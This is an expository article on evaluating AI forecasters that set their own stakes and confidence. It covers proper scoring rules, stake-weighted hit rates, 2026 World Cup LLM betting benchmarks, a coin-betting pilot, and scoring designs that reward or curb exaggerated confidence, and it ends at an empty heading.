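# Scoring AI forecasters that choose their own stakes and confidence

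## Forecasts, stakes and scores: the basic ideas

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event, such as rain tomorrow or a bill passing by June, as a number between 0 and 1. Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that judges these numbers once the outcomes are known. Much of it comes from meteorology, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, some of which forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), although the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. In a separate tournament, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professionals outscored a team of the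 ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Some AI forecasters also decide how much to stake on each forecast, and that choice can change how their record looks. Suppose an agent makes ten yes/no forecasts. It gives seven of the events a 60% chance and bets $10 on each of them happening. It gives the other three a 90% chance and bets $100 on each. All ten bets are at even odds, so the agent gains the amount staked if it wins and loses that amount if it doesn't. Seven of the ten events happen. The agent wins six of the seven small bets but only one of the three large ones.

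The agent was right on 70% of its forecasts. With a flat stake, the same on every forecast, its return on investment (ROI) would have been 40%. With the stakes it actually chose, it won $160 and lost $210, an ROI of about −14% on the $370 staked. If all three large bets had won and only four of the small ones had, the agent would still have been right 70% of the time, with a flat-stake ROI of 40%, but it would have gained $310, or 84% of what it staked.

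The agent's confidence is the probability it states or, in some set-ups, a level it picks from a menu. Its stake, or wager, is the amount of money, points or weight it puts at risk on one forecast. Its bankroll is everything it has available to stake at that moment. Whether a stake is large depends on the bankroll, so $100 is a small bet for an agent with $10,000 but nearly everything for one with $120. The agent's track record is the full list of its forecasts, with the outcome and stake for each.

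If an evaluator ignores the stakes, the score loses any information they carry about which of the agent's forecasts were better. Weighting forecasts by stake keeps that information, but it also lets the agent decide how much each forecast counts, and the agent may do so for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The evaluator therefore has to work out when self-chosen stakes are informative and when they distort the score.

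### Odds and edge

Odds determine how much a winning stake earns. Prediction markets express odds as the price, *q* dollars, of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A dollar staked at that price returns 1/*q* dollars on a win, for a net profit of (1 − *q*)/*q*. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) expresses odds as this net profit. Even odds correspond to a price of 50 cents. The price is also the break-even probability, because a bettor who pays *q* dollars for a contract on an event with probability *q* gains nothing on average.

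Edge is the expected profit per unit staked. If the event has probability *p*, the edge on a bet that it will happen is

*p*(1 − *q*)/*q* − (1 − *p*) = *p*/*q* − 1.

Whether a bet is good depends on its price as well as the event's probability. An event with a 50% chance has an edge of 25% at a price of 40 cents. An event with a 90% chance has an edge of about −5% at 95 cents, so it is a bad bet even though the event is very likely. An event with a 20% chance has an edge of 100% at 10 cents, though the bettor will usually lose. An agent that stakes sensibly will therefore sometimes put more on an event it doesn't expect to happen than on one it does.

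Bookmakers also build a margin into their odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four language models forecast all 104 matches and staked up to $100 of virtual money on each. The probabilities implied by the odds on win, draw and loss added up to about 1.05 on average, so a bettor with no better information than the bookmaker should expect to lose roughly 5 cents per dollar staked.

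Nobody observes the true *p*, so the agent acts on the edge it believes it has. In the ten-forecast example, that edge was 20% on the small bets and 80% on the large ones.

### Calibration and the two standard scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The example shows how an average can hide its absence. The agent's mean stated probability was 69% and 70% of the events happened, which looks excellent. But the events it put at 60% happened 86% of the time, and the events it put at 90% happened 33% of the time. (Ten forecasts are far too few to establish this about a real agent.)

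Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasts also need sharpness, the term Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* for how concentrated forecasts are. They describe the forecaster's goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

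The Brier score combines both in one number. It is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which makes it a natural baseline. The agent in the example averages 0.295, worse than always saying 50%, even though it got seven of its ten calls right. With the same number of correct calls, but more of them on its large bets, it would average 0.175.

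*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a standard way to break down the average Brier score. The score equals the uncertainty in the events themselves, minus a term for how well the forecasts sort events into more and less likely groups, plus a term for miscalibration. For the original ten forecasts, this gives 0.210 − 0.058 + 0.143 = 0.295. The sorting term is above zero because the agent's two confidence levels did separate the events, but in the wrong direction. Someone who knew this could have made good use of the forecasts by reversing them.

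The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His paper *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) also used ten yes/no forecasts, in his case of rain. They scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which matched how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones for yes/no events. Ding and colleagues likewise sum over win, draw and loss, so their models' scores of about 0.47 can't be compared directly with scores on a 0-to-1 scale.

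The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterwards.

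Choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores can change rankings a good deal. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers scored ten people on the same 21 questions about world events and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their ranks under the two scores. One person who liked extreme forecasts came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score.

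### Why honesty is the best policy under a proper score

Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" by choosing a forecast for its effect on the score instead of reporting what they thought would happen. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to gain by doing this, and strictly proper if every forecast other than the honest one has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

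The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose the agent believes the event has probability *p* and states *f*. It expects to pay (1 − *f*)² with probability *p* and *f*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the stated forecast *f*, and (*f* − *p*)² is zero when *f* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by stating its belief *p*. The expected logarithmic score is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), and setting its derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *f* = *p* again.

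The squaring is essential. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). This is a straight line in *f*, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1 unless *p* is exactly one half.

Thinking of a forecast as a series of small bets also shows why the Brier score works. Moving from 0.60 to 0.61 improves the score by 0.0079 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.0121 if it doesn't, so this bet breaks even at a probability of 0.605. The next step, to 0.62, breaks even at 0.615. The break-even probability keeps rising with each step, so an agent that believes the event has a 70% chance takes every step up to 0.70 and then stops. The general formula that Merkle and Steyvers use builds every proper score for yes/no events in this way. The Brier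 score gives all the steps equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives much more to the steps near 0 and 1.

The guarantee holds only for an agent that tries to maximize its expected score. MacKay points out that a non-linear function of a proper score is generally improper, so a bonus for passing some threshold can break the guarantee. He also notes that the incentive is weak near the truth. A forecast that is off by 0.1 worsens the expected score by only 0.01, which is small compared with the luck in any one outcome.

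The first of these limits applies to Kučinskas and colleagues' own "Brier Index", which is one minus the square root of the Brier score. The index can't be strictly proper on a single question, although they say that preserving the order of scores keeps it strictly proper. The square root of a single squared error is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which they show to be improper. The problem mostly disappears over hundreds of questions, because no single outcome changes the average much.

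### Three ways for an agent to set its own weight

**Stating a probability.** *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that assign the same event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Both make the same yes/no call, but the second stakes more on it. Its Brier penalty is 0.0025 if the event happens and about 0.90 if it doesn't, compared with about 0.20 and 0.30 for the first model. A forecaster that states a probability is therefore already choosing how much weight its forecast carries. A proper score makes that choice safe to leave to the forecaster, because exaggerating worsens its expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same logic to training by including a proper score in a language model's reward, which in standard practice depends only on correctness.

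**Picking a level from a menu.** Here the evaluator writes the payoffs and the agent chooses a row. Suppose the levels pay +1/−1, +2/−2 and +3/−3 for right and wrong answers. Anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong should pick the top level every time, and the choice then carries almost no information. The remedy is to make penalties grow faster than rewards. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, describes a menu for medical students that does so:

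| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected mark at probability *p* | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | *p* | below 0.67 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| 3 | +3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 | above 0.80 |

The switching points are where neighbouring options have equal expected marks. Across 17 exams, the correlation between marks on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions was 0.859 under this menu and 0.814 under plain counting, so the students' own weights added information about ability. However, the students had plenty of practice at the scheme, and Gardner-Medwin had adjusted scores upwards where their confidence was out of line.

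*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave the same menu to 31 language models. Their ranking under this menu was close to their ranking by accuracy alone. Asking for full probabilities and scoring them with the Brier score changed the ranking more than rewording the prompt did.

The smallest menu has two options, answer or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for an error, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A menu can reward honesty as well as a proper score does, but only if its penalties are calculated this way, and each choice shows only a range for the forecaster's confidence, not an exact value.

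**Choosing a stake at given odds.** An agent's belief is hardest to infer in this case. Expected profit is the stake times the edge, so at a fixed price the hundredth dollar is as good a bet as the first. Under the Brier score, a worsening price stops a forecaster from exaggerating, but there is no such limit here. An agent that only wants the highest expected profit stakes all it can whenever it believes its edge is positive, and nothing otherwise. At even odds, it stakes the same amount whether its belief is 55% or 95%, so the evaluator learns only which side of the price the belief was on. An agent that dislikes risk will hold something back, but how much depends on its bankroll and risk tolerance as well as its belief.

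Tying the stake more closely to the belief requires a further rule. The rule can set what the agent maximises, as in Kelly staking, which aims to grow the bankroll, or how money is paid out, as in wagering mechanisms, which divide participants' stakes by accuracy. An agent with good probabilities still needs such a rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* compares two groups of language models and finds that the group with better calibration and Brier accuracy lost more money.

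Stakes can still be informative when models choose them freely. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), language models bet a fictional currency on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were correct about 99% of the time, and bets under 1,000 about 74%. In the World Cup results, Grok's stakes rose closely with its confidence (correlation 0.85), but Claude's fell slightly (−0.20) because it put its larger bets on outcomes it considered unlikely but underpriced. That is reasonable if those outcomes really are underpriced. Claude lost 18% of what it staked over 73 bets, which could be due to poor judgement of value or bad luck.

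## What unweighted and stake-weighted metrics each measure

Evaluators commonly summarize a record of staked forecasts with six figures. The hit rate (the share of forecasts that were right) and the mean Brier score count every forecast equally. The stake-weighted versions of these two multiply each forecast's result by its stake, add up the products and divide by the total staked, so a $100 forecast counts ten times as much as a $10 one. Net profit is what the agent won minus what it lost. ROI is net profit divided by either the total staked or the starting bankroll, and this section uses the total staked.

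The table shows all six metrics for the ten-forecast example from the previous section, which had seven $10 bets and three $100 bets at even odds. In one version, two of the $100 bets lose, and in the other, all three win.

| Metric | Two large bets lose | All large bets win |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
| Mean Brier score | 0.295 | 0.175 |
| Stake-weighted hit rate | 43% | 92% |
| Stake-weighted Brier score | 0.476 | 0.055 |
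| Net profit | −$50 | +$310 |
| ROI | −14% | +84% |

The two records have the same hit rate. Their mean Brier scores differ, but only because the agent also stated a higher probability on its large bets. If it had stated 70% every time and varied only its stakes, both records would have had a mean Brier score of 0.21, and only the other four figures would have differed.

### How stakes change an average

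A short identity gives the exact size of the gap between a weighted and an unweighted hit rate. Let *s* be the stake on a forecast, and let *c* be 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. The stake-weighted hit rate is the mean of *s* × *c* divided by the mean of *s*. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so

mean(*sc*) = mean(*s*) × mean(*c*) + cov(*s*, *c*).

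Dividing by the mean stake, and noting that mean(*c*) is the ordinary hit rate, gives

stake-weighted hit rate − hit rate = cov(*s*, *c*) / mean(*s*).

Four forecasts are enough to check it. The mean stake here is $30 and the hit rate is 0.75.

| Stake | Right? | Stake minus mean | Result minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | −20 | +0.25 | −5 |
| $20 | 0 | −10 | −0.75 | +7.5 |
| $30 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
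| $60 | 1 | +30 | +0.25 | +7.5 |

The products average 2.5, which is the covariance. Dividing it by the mean stake of $30 gives 0.083, so the stake-weighted hit rate should be 0.833. Counting directly gives the same result, since $100 of the $120 staked was on correct forecasts. In the first version of the ten-forecast example, the covariance is −9.9 and the mean stake is $37, which accounts for the fall from 70% to 43%.

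The derivation also holds when *c* takes values other than 0 and 1. If *c* is the squared error, the identity gives the gap between the weighted and unweighted Brier scores. If *c* is the return on each dollar staked, the identity gives the gap between the agent's actual ROI and the ROI it would have earned by staking the same amount on each of those bets. This second gap is the part of ROI that comes from sizing the bets rather than choosing them.

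The covariance depends on how much the stakes vary as well as on how well they track results. The gap equals the correlation between stake and correctness, times the standard deviation of the stakes divided by their mean, times √(*h*(1 − *h*)), where *h* is the hit rate. An agent that stakes $100 on every forecast has a gap of zero, even if it knows which forecasts are unreliable. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't judge its own reliability.

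The identity also applies to each agent's record separately, not to comparisons between agents. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants forecast the whole football tournament before it began, and found no relation between an assistant's average confidence and its accuracy (correlation −0.06). Ten assistants are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Even a true correlation of zero would show only that the more confident assistants weren't more accurate. Each assistant might still have been more confident on the matches it got right.

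### Who sets the weights

Weighted scores are much older than AI agents that bet, but the evaluator usually sets the weights. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) uses data from a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Competitors updated their forecasts daily, and some questions stayed open for a week and others for months. The organizers averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions, so each question counted equally and a single day's forecast on a long question counted for little. A plain average over all the daily forecasts would have let the longest questions dominate.

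Merkle and Hartman showed that the breakdown of the Brier score into uncertainty, miscalibration and discrimination (the sorting term of the previous section) still holds under this weighting, provided each part uses the same weights. They compared four forecasting systems on 76 questions. The system with the best discrimination, 0.607, also had the worst miscalibration, 0.198, and finished last with a score of 0.353. The winner scored 0.320, with nearly the same discrimination and a miscalibration of 0.149.

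Uncertainty was 0.769 for all four systems because they all answered the same questions with the same weights. This made the comparison fair, but the weights may no longer be the same when agents choose their own. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives half its events a 50% chance and the other half 95%. Its expected mean Brier score is 0.149. If it stakes nine times as much on the 95% events, its expected stake-weighted score falls to 0.068, even though its probabilities haven't changed.

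Weights set by the evaluator can also matter a good deal. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models seven questions about each World Cup match and fixed the points in advance, from 4 for a correct handicap pick to 1 for correctly predicting whether the total goals would be odd or even. Claude finished first, 22 points ahead of GPT on the match questions, with six more correct handicap picks, worth 24 points. If every question had counted equally, Claude would have led by about two correct picks out of several hundred.

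*StakeBench* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its weights from people outside the test. Language models read comments by prediction-market traders and inferred which side each trader had bet on. When GPT-5.5 gave an answer, it was right 59.9% of the time, or 67.8% when its answers were weighted by the size of the trader's position. The weight is the logarithm of one plus the stake, so a $10,000 position counts about four times as much as a $10 one instead of a thousand times. By the identity, the higher weighted figure means that GPT-5.5 read the comments of traders with larger positions more accurately. It doesn't measure whether GPT-5.5 knew which of its own answers were reliable, since the stakes weren't its own.

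### Four models and a bookmaker at the 2026 World Cup

In the World Cup benchmark by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web about a day before each match, then gave probabilities and chose stakes of up to $100. Bets were settled on the score after 90 minutes and paid at real bookmaker odds. The last row of the table shows a baseline that bets $100 on the bookmaker's favourite in every match. Its Brier score is calculated from the probabilities implied by the odds.

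| | Top pick right | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Net profit | ROI | Bets won | Stake–confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 32.9% | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 50.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
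| Flat $100 on favourite | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 68.3% | n/a |

The four models shared the same top pick in 92% of matches, and their Brier scores all lay between 0.4705 and 0.4828. Their betting results differed much more. Claude was the only model to lose money, even though its Brier score was slightly better than the others'.

The ranking also depends on whether one uses net profit or ROI. ChatGPT had about twice Gemini's ROI but little more than a third of its net profit, because Gemini staked nearly six times as much. The baseline made more money than any model, but Grok had a slightly higher ROI. Net profit is relevant to someone deciding which model to give a fixed sum per match, while ROI is more useful for judging how well the models picked their bets, since it doesn't reward an agent just for betting more.

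Claude's top pick was right in 66% of matches, but only 33% of its bets won. These rates can differ because 58% of its bets were against the bookmaker's favourite. Whether a hit rate is profitable depends on the prices paid. Claude's bets weren't profitable, but they would have been at the same hit rate if the average price had been low enough.

Grok's record shows a related problem with stake-weighted hit rates. Its stakes followed its confidence but correlated only 0.13 with the edge it claimed over the bookmaker. Ding and colleagues report that favourites with an implied chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time, while heavy favourites at about 81% won roughly as often as the odds implied. With the bookmaker's margin of about 5% added back, these figures imply returns of very roughly +23%, +20% and −5%. The moderate favourites were the profitable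 bets, but an agent that stakes by confidence puts the most on heavy favourites, which raises its stake-weighted hit rate without necessarily raising its ROI.

Grok's stakes seem to have added little. It backed the favourite in 99 of its 104 bets, so a flat stake on the same picks should have returned close to the baseline's 10.0%, and Grok earned 10.3%. A high correlation between stake and confidence shows that an agent stakes more when it states higher confidence, but not that its larger bets earn better returns, which depends on the covariance between stake and return.

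According to the paper's abstract, betting against the market was "unprofitable for all four" models, but its results table shows that only three lost money this way. Those three lost between 12% and 24%, while Grok made 33% on its five bets against the market. Five bets are almost no evidence of skill, and one different result could have wiped out Grok's gain.

### What 104 matches can show

Luck could easily explain most of these differences. A fairly priced bet at 60 cents has a standard deviation of about 82% of the stake. Over 104 equal bets, the average return has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so luck could easily move it 16 points either way. Neither Grok's +10.3% nor the baseline's +10.0% is clearly different from zero.

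The uncertainty is greater for Claude, which made fewer bets at longer odds. For 73 equal bets at 33 cents, the standard error is about 17 points, so its −18.1% return is also compatible with breaking even. Unequal stakes widen these ranges further because they reduce the effective sample size.

The comparison with the bookmaker also depends on which score and which matches are used. The paper's summary, "No agent beats the market", is true of Brier scores over the whole tournament, but Claude missed the bookmaker's 0.4688 by only 0.0017. Under the logarithmic score, Grok and Claude both came out slightly ahead of the bookmaker. In the 32 knockout matches, three of the four models had better Brier scores than the bookmaker. One can reasonably conclude that the models forecast about as well as the odds.

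Wang and colleagues used bootstrapping to measure how much luck matters. They drew 104 matches at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the table, repeating this 10,000 times. Claude came first in only 53.6% of the draws. Its 22-point lead over GPT had a 95% interval from −49 to +94, even with seven scored questions per match. The six models averaged 63.9% on match outcomes, against 64.4% for always backing the side favoured by the handicap line. The same version of Claude topped one World Cup table and finished last by ROI in another, but the tasks and scoring were different, and neither result can be relied on to repeat.

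### Profit without better forecasts

Even with unlimited data, ROI wouldn't measure forecasting skill. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and a contract on it costs 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%. A is closer to the truth and has an expected Brier score of 0.2625 against B's 0.33 (lower is better). But A's forecast is below the price, so A bets against the event and loses 20% of its stake on average. B's forecast is much too high, but it is above the price, as the true probability is, so B bets on the event and gains 20% on average.

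*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* turns this into an exact relation. Suppose an agent with forecast *p* buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts at price *q*, where a negative number means betting against the event. With *o* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, its profit is

2(*p* − *q*)(*o* − *q*) = [(*q* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The part in square brackets is the agent's Brier advantage over the market price. The last term is the agent's squared disagreement with the price, which is never negative. In the example, B buys 0.8 of a contract. Its Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but its squared disagreement adds 0.16, so its expected profit is 8 cents. The paper proves a general version for every proper score and subtracts the cost of moving the price when few other people are trading.

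If the market price is exactly right, an agent that departs from it loses as much in expected Brier score as it gains from the disagreement term, so its expected profit is zero. When the price is wrong, though, an agent can profit with forecasts that are worse than the price. For example, with one version of the paper's prompt, GPT-5.5 had a simulated ROI of +16.8% over 842 events, made up of −15.4 points from its Brier score relative to the market and +32.2 points from disagreement.

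In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) use theory, simulation and data from three sports to show that a model can make money, by luck or systematically, without being more accurate than the market. They conclude that returns are a fair measure of profitability but not of accuracy.

Returns also depend on the quality of the odds data. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023), a correction study of online betting markets, found that simulated profits are very sensitive to outlying odds, and that even well-regarded public databases contain errors. A single price recorded as far too high can produce a large fictitious win. Ding and colleagues took their World Cup odds from public previews, mostly one bookmaker's opening prices, and had to correct one line whose implied margin was impossible. An error like that would directly affect the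 models' ROI but not their Brier scores, which don't use the odds.

### The LLMCoin pilot

Even odds remove the price problem because every winning coin earns the same amount. Todasco's pilot used even odds. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 maths and logic questions. Each predictor did three runs with bets and three without, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition across the three predictors.

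In the betting runs, a predictor started with a million "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction. There were four rounds of 25 questions, and its stakes in a round couldn't add up to more than its bankroll. After each round it saw the results and its new balance. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.089). Within the betting runs, accuracy rose with each step up in stake:

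| Stake in coins | Bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

These bands don't give the exact stakes, so the stake-weighted hit rate is an estimate. Assuming every stake was at the midpoint of its band gives 88.4%, and using the geometric midpoint, which is lower, gives 89.3%. The first assumption implies total profits of 59 million coins and the second 47 million. The nine runs actually made about 51 million, so the true hit rate is probably between the two figures. The estimate is therefore 88–89%, about seven points above the unweighted figure.

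Todasco reads this pattern as a confidence signal. But bankrolls and accuracy both rose as the rounds went on.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bankroll at the start | 1.0M | 1.5M | 2.6M | 4.2M |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 79.1% | 84.4% | 87.2% |

A predictor that spread its whole bankroll evenly over the 150 bets in each round would have staked about 6,700 coins per bet in round 1 and 28,000 in round 4. Its later bets would have been both larger and more accurate, even though its stakes within a round carried no information. Stake size pooled across rounds therefore partly reflects when each bet was made.

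Weighting each round's accuracy by the average bankroll at its start gives 83.8%, which is 2.3 points above the unweighted 81.5%. On these estimates, bankroll growth over time accounts for only about a third of the seven-point gap. The rest would have to come from differences within rounds or between runs.

Some runs show directly that stakes were informative within a round. At even odds, a predictor can double its bankroll in one round only by staking practically all of it on correct predictions. Qwen's first run went from 1.0 to 2.0 million coins in round 1. Allowing for rounding, at least 97% of the coins it staked were on correct predictions, although only 76.7% of its predictions were correct. In its second run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in round 1, then went from 1.0 to 1.9 million in round 2. That requires a stake-weighted hit rate of at least 92%, while the unweighted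 rate was 74.7%. The same calculation can't show whether stakes were informative in Grok's first run, because the minimum it gives is below the actual accuracy in all four rounds.

Large bets may have been accurate simply because the predictors had worked out which models were good. Four of the six answering models got between 90% and 97% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A predictor that always bet on the four strong models to succeed and the two weak ones to fail would have been right 86% of the time, without reading any of the questions. If it had bet only on the four strong models, it would have been right 94% of the time.

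That is real knowledge of which predictions are safe, and it might be useful to an evaluator, but it's different from knowing which questions a given model will get wrong. An evaluator could test for the second kind by comparing larger and smaller bets on the same answering model in the same round. The evidence also amounts to fewer than nine independent runs, since two of Grok's three betting runs had identical accuracy in every round.

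### Which metric answers which question

The right metric depends on what the evaluator wants to know about the agent.

| Question | Metric | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| How well does it forecast? | Mean Brier score, with equal weights or weights set by the evaluator | The market's score, or another forecaster's, on the same questions |
| Does it know which of its forecasts are reliable? | Stake-weighted minus unweighted hit rate | The same gap within each round and type of question |
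| How much money did it make? | Net profit, and ROI with its denominator stated | A flat stake on the same bets, and a flat stake on the favourite |

For the second question, dividing each stake by the bankroll at that moment helps keep later bets from counting for more just because the agent has become richer. The metric also works best when all bets have similar odds. An agent that looks for underpriced outsiders, as Claude did at the World Cup, may put its largest stakes on bets it expects to lose, and a low stake-weighted hit rate wouldn't show that it misjudged its own reliability. For an agent like that, the better test is whether its ROI exceeds the ROI of flat stakes on the same bets.

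## Scores that reward exaggerated confidence, and how to repair them

The metrics compared so far treat the agent's stakes and stated confidence as fixed, but an agent that knows how it will be scored can choose both to raise its score. Some natural-looking scores reward exaggerating. This happens even with one agent and one evaluator, as long as the agent tries to maximize its expected score.

### Linear scores and all-or-nothing stakes

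Suppose an evaluator adds the agent's confidence to its score when it is right and subtracts it when it is wrong. An agent that states confidence *r* and has probability *p* of being right expects

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*r* = *r*(2*p* − 1).

If *p* is above one half, the expected score rises with *r* up to 1, so the agent should claim certainty. An agent that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.12 if it honestly states 0.6, and 0.20 if it states 1. Exaggeration can also reverse a ranking. An honest agent that is 70% sure of every answer has an expected score of 0.28 per question, while an agent that is only 65% sure but always claims certainty has an expected score of 0.30.

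Stakes at even odds follow the same formula, with the stake in place of *r*, so the best stake is always the largest or smallest allowed. Pools of several agents can produce the same all-or-nothing stakes.

A limited bankroll changes this less than one might expect. In the first round of Todasco's LLMCoin pilot, each predictor had a million coins and could stake at most 100,000 on one prediction. To maximise its expected profit, it should have staked about that much on each of its ten surest predictions and a single coin on each of the other 140. Its stakes would then have shown only which ten predictions it trusted most. But few of the models' stakes came near the limit, which is one reason the stakes were as informative as they were.

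Exam designers have made the same mistake with menus. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes a real scheme in which students chose whether to gain 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and lose the same number for a wrong one, like the faulty menu in the first section. Only the top level or a blank made sense, so students who chose a lower level when unsure, perhaps on a teacher's advice, could expect fewer marks than equally able students who were brash or had worked this out.

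### Putting all the weight on one question

An agent can game a stake-weighted average without misstating any probability. Suppose it faces ten questions and has a 90% chance of being right on one and a 60% chance on each of the other nine. With equal stakes, its expected hit rate is 63%. If it puts nearly all its stake on the 90% question, its expected stake-weighted hit rate approaches 90%, though it knows no more than before.

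Moving weight to a question raises the average whenever the agent's chance of being right on that question is above the current average, so the agent always does best by adding stake to its surest question. It isn't penalized for the larger stake because the evaluator divides by the total staked. Limiting the range of stakes reduces the gain. If the largest stake can be at most 100 times the smallest, the agent can reach an average of 87.5%. A limit of ten times lowers that to 76%, and a limit of two times lowers it to 65%.

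A proper score doesn't solve this, because the choice of stakes can make a Brier score misleadingly good too, as the previous section showed. Here the same shift of weight improves the expected score from 0.225 to about 0.09. Honest probabilities are still the best choice for any given set of stakes, but the Brier score doesn't make the agent choose sensible stakes.

The evaluator also gets much less evidence. The final hit rate will be close to 100% nine times in ten and close to zero otherwise, because it now depends almost entirely on one of the ten questions.

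### Making losses grow faster than gains

The repair is to make each extra unit of stake riskier than the last. Suppose a stake of *w* wins *w* points if the agent is right and loses *w*²/2 if it is wrong. The expected score is

*pw* − (1 − *p*)*w*²/2.

The derivative of the expected score with respect to *w* is *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*, which is zero at *w* = *p*/(1 − *p*) and negative for any larger *w*. The best stake therefore equals the odds in favour of being right, and the evaluator can recover the agent's belief *p* as *w*/(1 + *w*).

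| Belief | Best stake | Points won if right | Points lost if wrong | Expected score | Expected score if it stakes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.45 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 40.5 | 4.05 | 2.8 |

Under this rule an agent that is 60% sure no longer gains by staking as much as one that is 80% sure. Any loss that gets steadily steeper, not just the squared loss, will separate different beliefs, because if a stake of *w* loses *L*(*w*), the agent should keep raising its stake until the slope of *L* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). At even odds the slope is always 1, so the agent stakes either nothing or as much as it can.

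The evaluator still has to use the total score or the average score per question. Dividing by the total staked would again distort the agent's choice of stake, in a different way. On a single question, the expected score per unit staked would be *p* − (1 − *p*)*w*/2, so the agent would do best with the smallest stake allowed.

Very confident agents also risk very large losses. An agent that is 99% sure should stake 99 points, and it loses about 4,900 points if it is wrong. One such error could outweigh hundreds of good forecasts, so an evaluator may prefer a menu with a maximum stake.

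### Certainty-based marking

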